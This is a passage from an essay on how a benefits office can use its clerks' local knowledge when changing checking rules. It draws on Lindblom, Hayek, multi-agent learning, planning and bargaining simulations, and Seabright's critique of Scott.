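People may also distort the information they send upwards. Lindblom listed this among the difficulties of dividing up a large decision. In a later talk at the University of Minnesota, summarised by Kolderie (1983) in *Two Different Ways of Doing Something*, he said that people at different levels of a centralised structure have an interest in doing so. If managers judged clerks by the share of checks that found errors, clerks might record checks that found none as something else, making the larger data set less accurate.

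Hayek proposed leaving such decisions to the "man on the spot". That person still needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek argued that prices provide that information. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users economise without knowing what caused the shortage.

The office could copy this arrangement. Managers might charge each local team £30 for a check and credit it with £120 for an error found. Clerks would then check any claim they thought had more than a 25% chance of containing an error. If queues grew, managers could raise the threshold to 37.5% by raising the charge to £45. This would work even if clerks didn't know why queues had grown and managers didn't know how clerks recognised doubtful claims. A small change in the charge would still use the clerks' knowledge, whereas checking claims at random would discard it, even if the checking rate stayed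 exactly the same. Managers would still have to include the harm of delay in the charge and watch for clerks who used their freedom badly.

### Letting many programs learn together

Cox replies to Hayek that machine learning no longer needs one central mind. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, many programs each observe part of a system, act on what they observe and learn alongside one another. Cox describes an experiment in which programs managed different parts of a supply chain. Each sent its policy and local costs to a central controller, which returned the best policies so far. The resulting policies cut costs substantially compared with human managers, in one case by 80%.

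When many programs learn at once, each one's changes can upset what the others have learned. "Win or learn fast", which Cox recommends to organisations, was originally a remedy for this. Bowling and Veloso showed in 2001 that programs using it could reach a stable arrangement in a variety of problems, even when their interests conflicted. The arrangement is stable because none can do better by changing course alone, but it can still be bad for all of them. In Cox's example of pollution, everybody would gain if everybody showed restraint, yet each does better by polluting. Cox also reports theoretical results suggesting that finding good joint policies will always be slow without some central control.

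The multi-agent methods counter the claim that only a market can use dispersed facts. They help less with the clerks' problem because each program receives its observations in a format that somebody designed. If no program can distinguish a new employer from an old second job, adding more programs won't help. Bendor also found that adding decision-makers can make matters worse when their problems conflict. Cox's suggestion that states and counties learn from one another's pollution rules is more promising, since people in each place can report things that nobody planned to measure. But Cox warns that some organisations copy the structure of an admired one without learning what made it work.

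Another reply is that a central planner with enough computing power might do well despite scattered knowledge. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compared a planner with two kinds of market in simulated economies of 150 industries. The planner could observe demand only with errors. Its average loss, a score that combined unmet needs, inequality, pollution and other harms, was about 0.10, compared with 0.27 for the better market. The planner did best in all 15 economies of the main test.

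However, Fernández Salguero lists several features of the design that favoured the planner. The planner had information about which industries supplied which others, while the firms did not use it. In a typical simulated economy, about 41% of industries had no firm at all. The planner's score for violating people's rights was fixed at zero. The simulation also had no truly polycentric system, in which regional planners, firms and households would each have some authority of their own. Since the list of industries was given from the start, the results provide little evidence about how a planner would discover a distinction missing from its data.

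### Objections that appear only in bargaining

Some of the knowledge an office needs does not exist until somebody makes a proposal. Claimants' advisers may not realise how much the order of checks matters to them until they see a plan that puts rent cases last. Lindblom relied on what he called partisan mutual adjustment to bring out such objections, using "partisan" to mean that each participant pursues their own aims.

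Lindblom credited Michael Polanyi, the philosopher who also wrote about tacit knowledge, with the best account of the process. In that account, several decision-makers share a problem that nobody can solve centrally. Each adjusts to the positions the others have taken, the others respond, and the process ends when nobody needs to adjust again. In the talk that Kolderie summarised, Lindblom compared this to people avoiding one another on a busy pavement without anyone directing them.

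Data about past behaviour can't contain an objection that nobody has formed yet. Managers could ask for objections in a survey, but it covers only the questions someone thought to include, and people can exaggerate without consequence. Bargaining reveals more because a party has to give something up. If the advisers accept a longer average wait in return for dealing with rent cases first, the managers learn something about claimants' priorities that no earlier file contained.

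The process may not lead to good decisions. Scharpf and Mohr (1994), in *Efficient Self-Coordination in Policy Networks*, simulated it with players who each had a few options and whose choices affected one another's results at random. When the players had two options each and simply responded to one another, they reached a stable arrangement in 90 of 100 runs with two players, but in only 6 of 100 with twelve.

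Giving every player a veto protected them from losses but often prevented any change. Letting players compensate the loser for dropping a veto helped only when there were few players. The gains below are averages over 30 runs from random starting points, on a scale with a maximum of 1.

| Players | Gain when anyone can refuse | Gain when losers can accept compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
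| 8 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Vetoes did less damage when the players started from the worst possible position, because most changes then helped nearly everyone.

Combining methods worked much better. Two or three players agreed on a joint plan, respected the others' vetoes and compensated anyone who would lose. With eight players and three options each, this achieved two-thirds to three-quarters of the highest possible total. A plan negotiated among all eight would achieve the maximum, but negotiating gets much harder as the group grows. For the office, this suggests that a manager, a clerk and a claimants' adviser should draft a change together, then negotiate with whoever objects.

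The simulation leaves out part of what makes bargaining useful. The program had exact figures for what each player would lose, while real parties can overstate their losses. The options were also fixed, so the players could not invent a new deal. Some interests are never represented in a negotiation. Scharpf and Mohr cite Mancur Olson's argument that the most widely shared interests are the hardest to organise. For example, people who claim benefits for two months a year are unlikely to form an association.

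Lindblom came to doubt that the method suited every problem. According to Scharpf and Mohr, he suggested in 1979 that it might be most useful for secondary issues, while "grand issues" would benefit from broad and sometimes utopian thinking. They think he conceded too much, and they offer their combined method partly to defend his original view.

### When local knowledge is wrong

Clerks may also be wrong. The records would look the same if they had never checked claims from people with familiar surnames, instead of claims from people with second jobs. A reformer who protects all unwritten practice will also protect any prejudice in it, along with the skill.

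Scott's critics have made a broader version of this point. DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, placed Scott's *Seeing Like a State* at the end of a long campaign against central planning by the Austrian school, to which Hayek belonged. In a 1999 review of the book for the *London Review of Books*, the economist Paul Seabright objected to the general case Scott built from his examples. He accepted that metis is valuable and needs defending but thought Scott greatly undervalued systematic knowledge.

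Seabright's first example is a vineyard in the Languedoc in southern France. A couple with no winemaking experience bought it in the early 1970s, followed the advice of two professors and produced a wine that critics compared with the best of Bordeaux. A stronger example is infant mortality, which has fallen dramatically, almost entirely because modern hygiene and public health displaced folk practices. In some places, it is still traditionally acceptable to cut umbilical cords with dirty, rusting sickles. Seabright also objected that Scott treated scientific agriculture and Soviet collectivisation as the same kind of failure, even though agricultural science has helped reduce extreme poverty.

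The evidence from medicine that long-established practice can be badly wrong is hard to dispute. The vineyard is only one success, and its owners chose to risk their own money on the experiment, whereas claimants do not choose the new rule an office applies to them and may have little money to risk. Seabright's examples therefore give the managers a good reason to test the clerks' practice, but not to assume that a formula would improve on it.

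The test can be small. Suppose the managers check 60 second-job claims at random and find errors in three. By Hoeffding's formula, at 95% confidence, the true error rate is at most about 23%, which is below the 25% at which checks pay for themselves. The clerks were right to leave these claims alone, and the test cost about £1,440. Errors in 30 of the 60 claims would have been good evidence that the clerks were wrong. The test would break any finite limit on the divergence of the new policy from the clerks' policy.

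### What the office can do before and during a step

The managers should begin by consulting the people who apply the rule, but a meeting may not be enough. In *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, Gogoll (2026) gives three reasons why staff knowledge may not inform a decision. The knowledge is spread across several people, those who have it may not realise it matters, and others may not believe them when they speak outside their usual role. In one example, a software developer knows that a system keeps data for 72 hours after a user deletes it, but sees this as a technical compromise rather than a privacy issue. The argument is theoretical, but it explains why asking clerks "does anyone have concerns?" might produce nothing.

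Clerks may find it easier to judge real cases than to describe their methods, just as Polanyi's witness can recognise a nose more easily than describe one. The managers could give two clerks the same 20 pairs of files, with identical codes for both files in each pair, and ask them separately which file in each pair they would check. If both clerks were guessing, they would agree on 15 or more pairs only about 2% of the time. Agreement that high suggests the clerks see something the codes leave out. The managers can then ask what it is, add it to the records if possible and check a random sample to see whether it predicts errors.

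The new rule should also leave clerks some discretion. Lindblom suggested in his 1983 talk that it may be better to make people responsible within a defined area than to hold them accountable for every action. The office might let clerks overrule the computer on one claim in ten if they give a one-line reason. A second person would review a random sample of these decisions, since discretion can hide favouritism. If clerks keep overruling the computer on the same sort of claim, the code probably needs splitting.

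Several local offices could try different versions of the change at the same time, while at least one keeps the old practice. If a rule works well in one town and badly in another with the same recorded mix of claims, something unrecorded probably differs between them. Staff from the two towns should then meet and compare cases. Keeping the old practice in one office also keeps its clerks skilled in it, in case the other offices need to go back.

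Finally, claimants and staff need a complaint process that can halt a step. A complaint could suspend the change for the people it affects for 30 days while someone who does not report to the managers behind the change investigates. The suspension should be temporary because permanent vetoes for every group could block nearly all changes. After the investigation, the office could withdraw the change, amend it or compensate those who lose from it. It should also telephone some of the affected people who have not complained, because those with the least time and help may be the last to object.
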